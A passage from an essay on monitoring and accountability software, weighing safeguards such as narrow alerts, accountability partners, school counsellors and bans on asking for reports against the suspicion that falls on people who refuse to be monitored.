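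Narrow alerts help her more, because they leave out most of her questions. In the earlier example, cutting *q* from 0.01 to 0.0005 would reduce the expected loss from asking a question from 10 to 0.5. But the categories have to be narrow in practice, and Boundrees also flags "sneaky behavior", which could include the ways a teenager keeps a conversation from her parents. Narrow alerts also make refusal harder to explain, because a parent can reasonably ask why anyone would object to an alert about suicide.

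A user who sees each report before the recipient does at least knows what the recipient will learn, and can prepare an explanation or hurry to find somewhere to stay. Meta's list of topics gives teenagers some of this benefit, though they see it at the same time as their parents. If users could also remove items, *q* would fall only if the recipient couldn't tell that anything was missing, because a visible gap would raise the same suspicion as a refusal. But undetectable removals would defeat the purpose of monitoring for people who chose it.

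For an adult, the choice of accountability partner probably matters most. Suppose a friend sees one question in ten, far more than the father in the earlier example, and tells her father about one in a hundred of those. Then *q* is 0.001, which is low enough for her to ask. This safeguard depends on the friend's discretion, but it takes little away from the people who chose the software, because the friend can still help someone who wants to give up pornography.

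Such a partner is harder to find for a teenager, because the people best placed to help in an emergency often have the most power over her. A school counsellor could receive alerts first and decide what the parents need to know, as happens with Gaggle in Vancouver. This would protect a girl with an abusive father, but it could delay a call to parents who would have helped. Parents who live with their daughter have a stronger claim to hear about her suicidal thoughts than about her views on scripture, so a counsellor could warn them that she is in danger without telling them about her religious doubts.

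None of the four safeguards removes the suspicion that falls on someone who refuses to take part. Some products, including ChatGPT and Covenant Eyes, add to it by telling the recipient when a user ends the arrangement. Such a notice makes sense for a suicidal teenager or a man who has asked for help, but it also means that no user can stop sharing without the recipient finding out.

Peppet considers rules against asking for information, disclosing it or using it, any of which could slow unraveling. A ban on disclosure would stop a man from sending reports to a friend, which seems too restrictive. A ban on asking would be milder. A church could forbid its leaders to ask who has the software, and a school could leave the question off its admission form. A ban on use would let people share whatever they liked, but a school could not refuse a child because of a parent's reports or the lack of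 them.

Such rules are paternalistic, as Peppet acknowledges, because they limit what people can gain by volunteering information. They are also hard to enforce in a small community. A pastor who has read a report cannot forget it, and a member who loses a role in the church may never learn why. An advantage of a ban on asking is that the member knows at once when someone breaks it.
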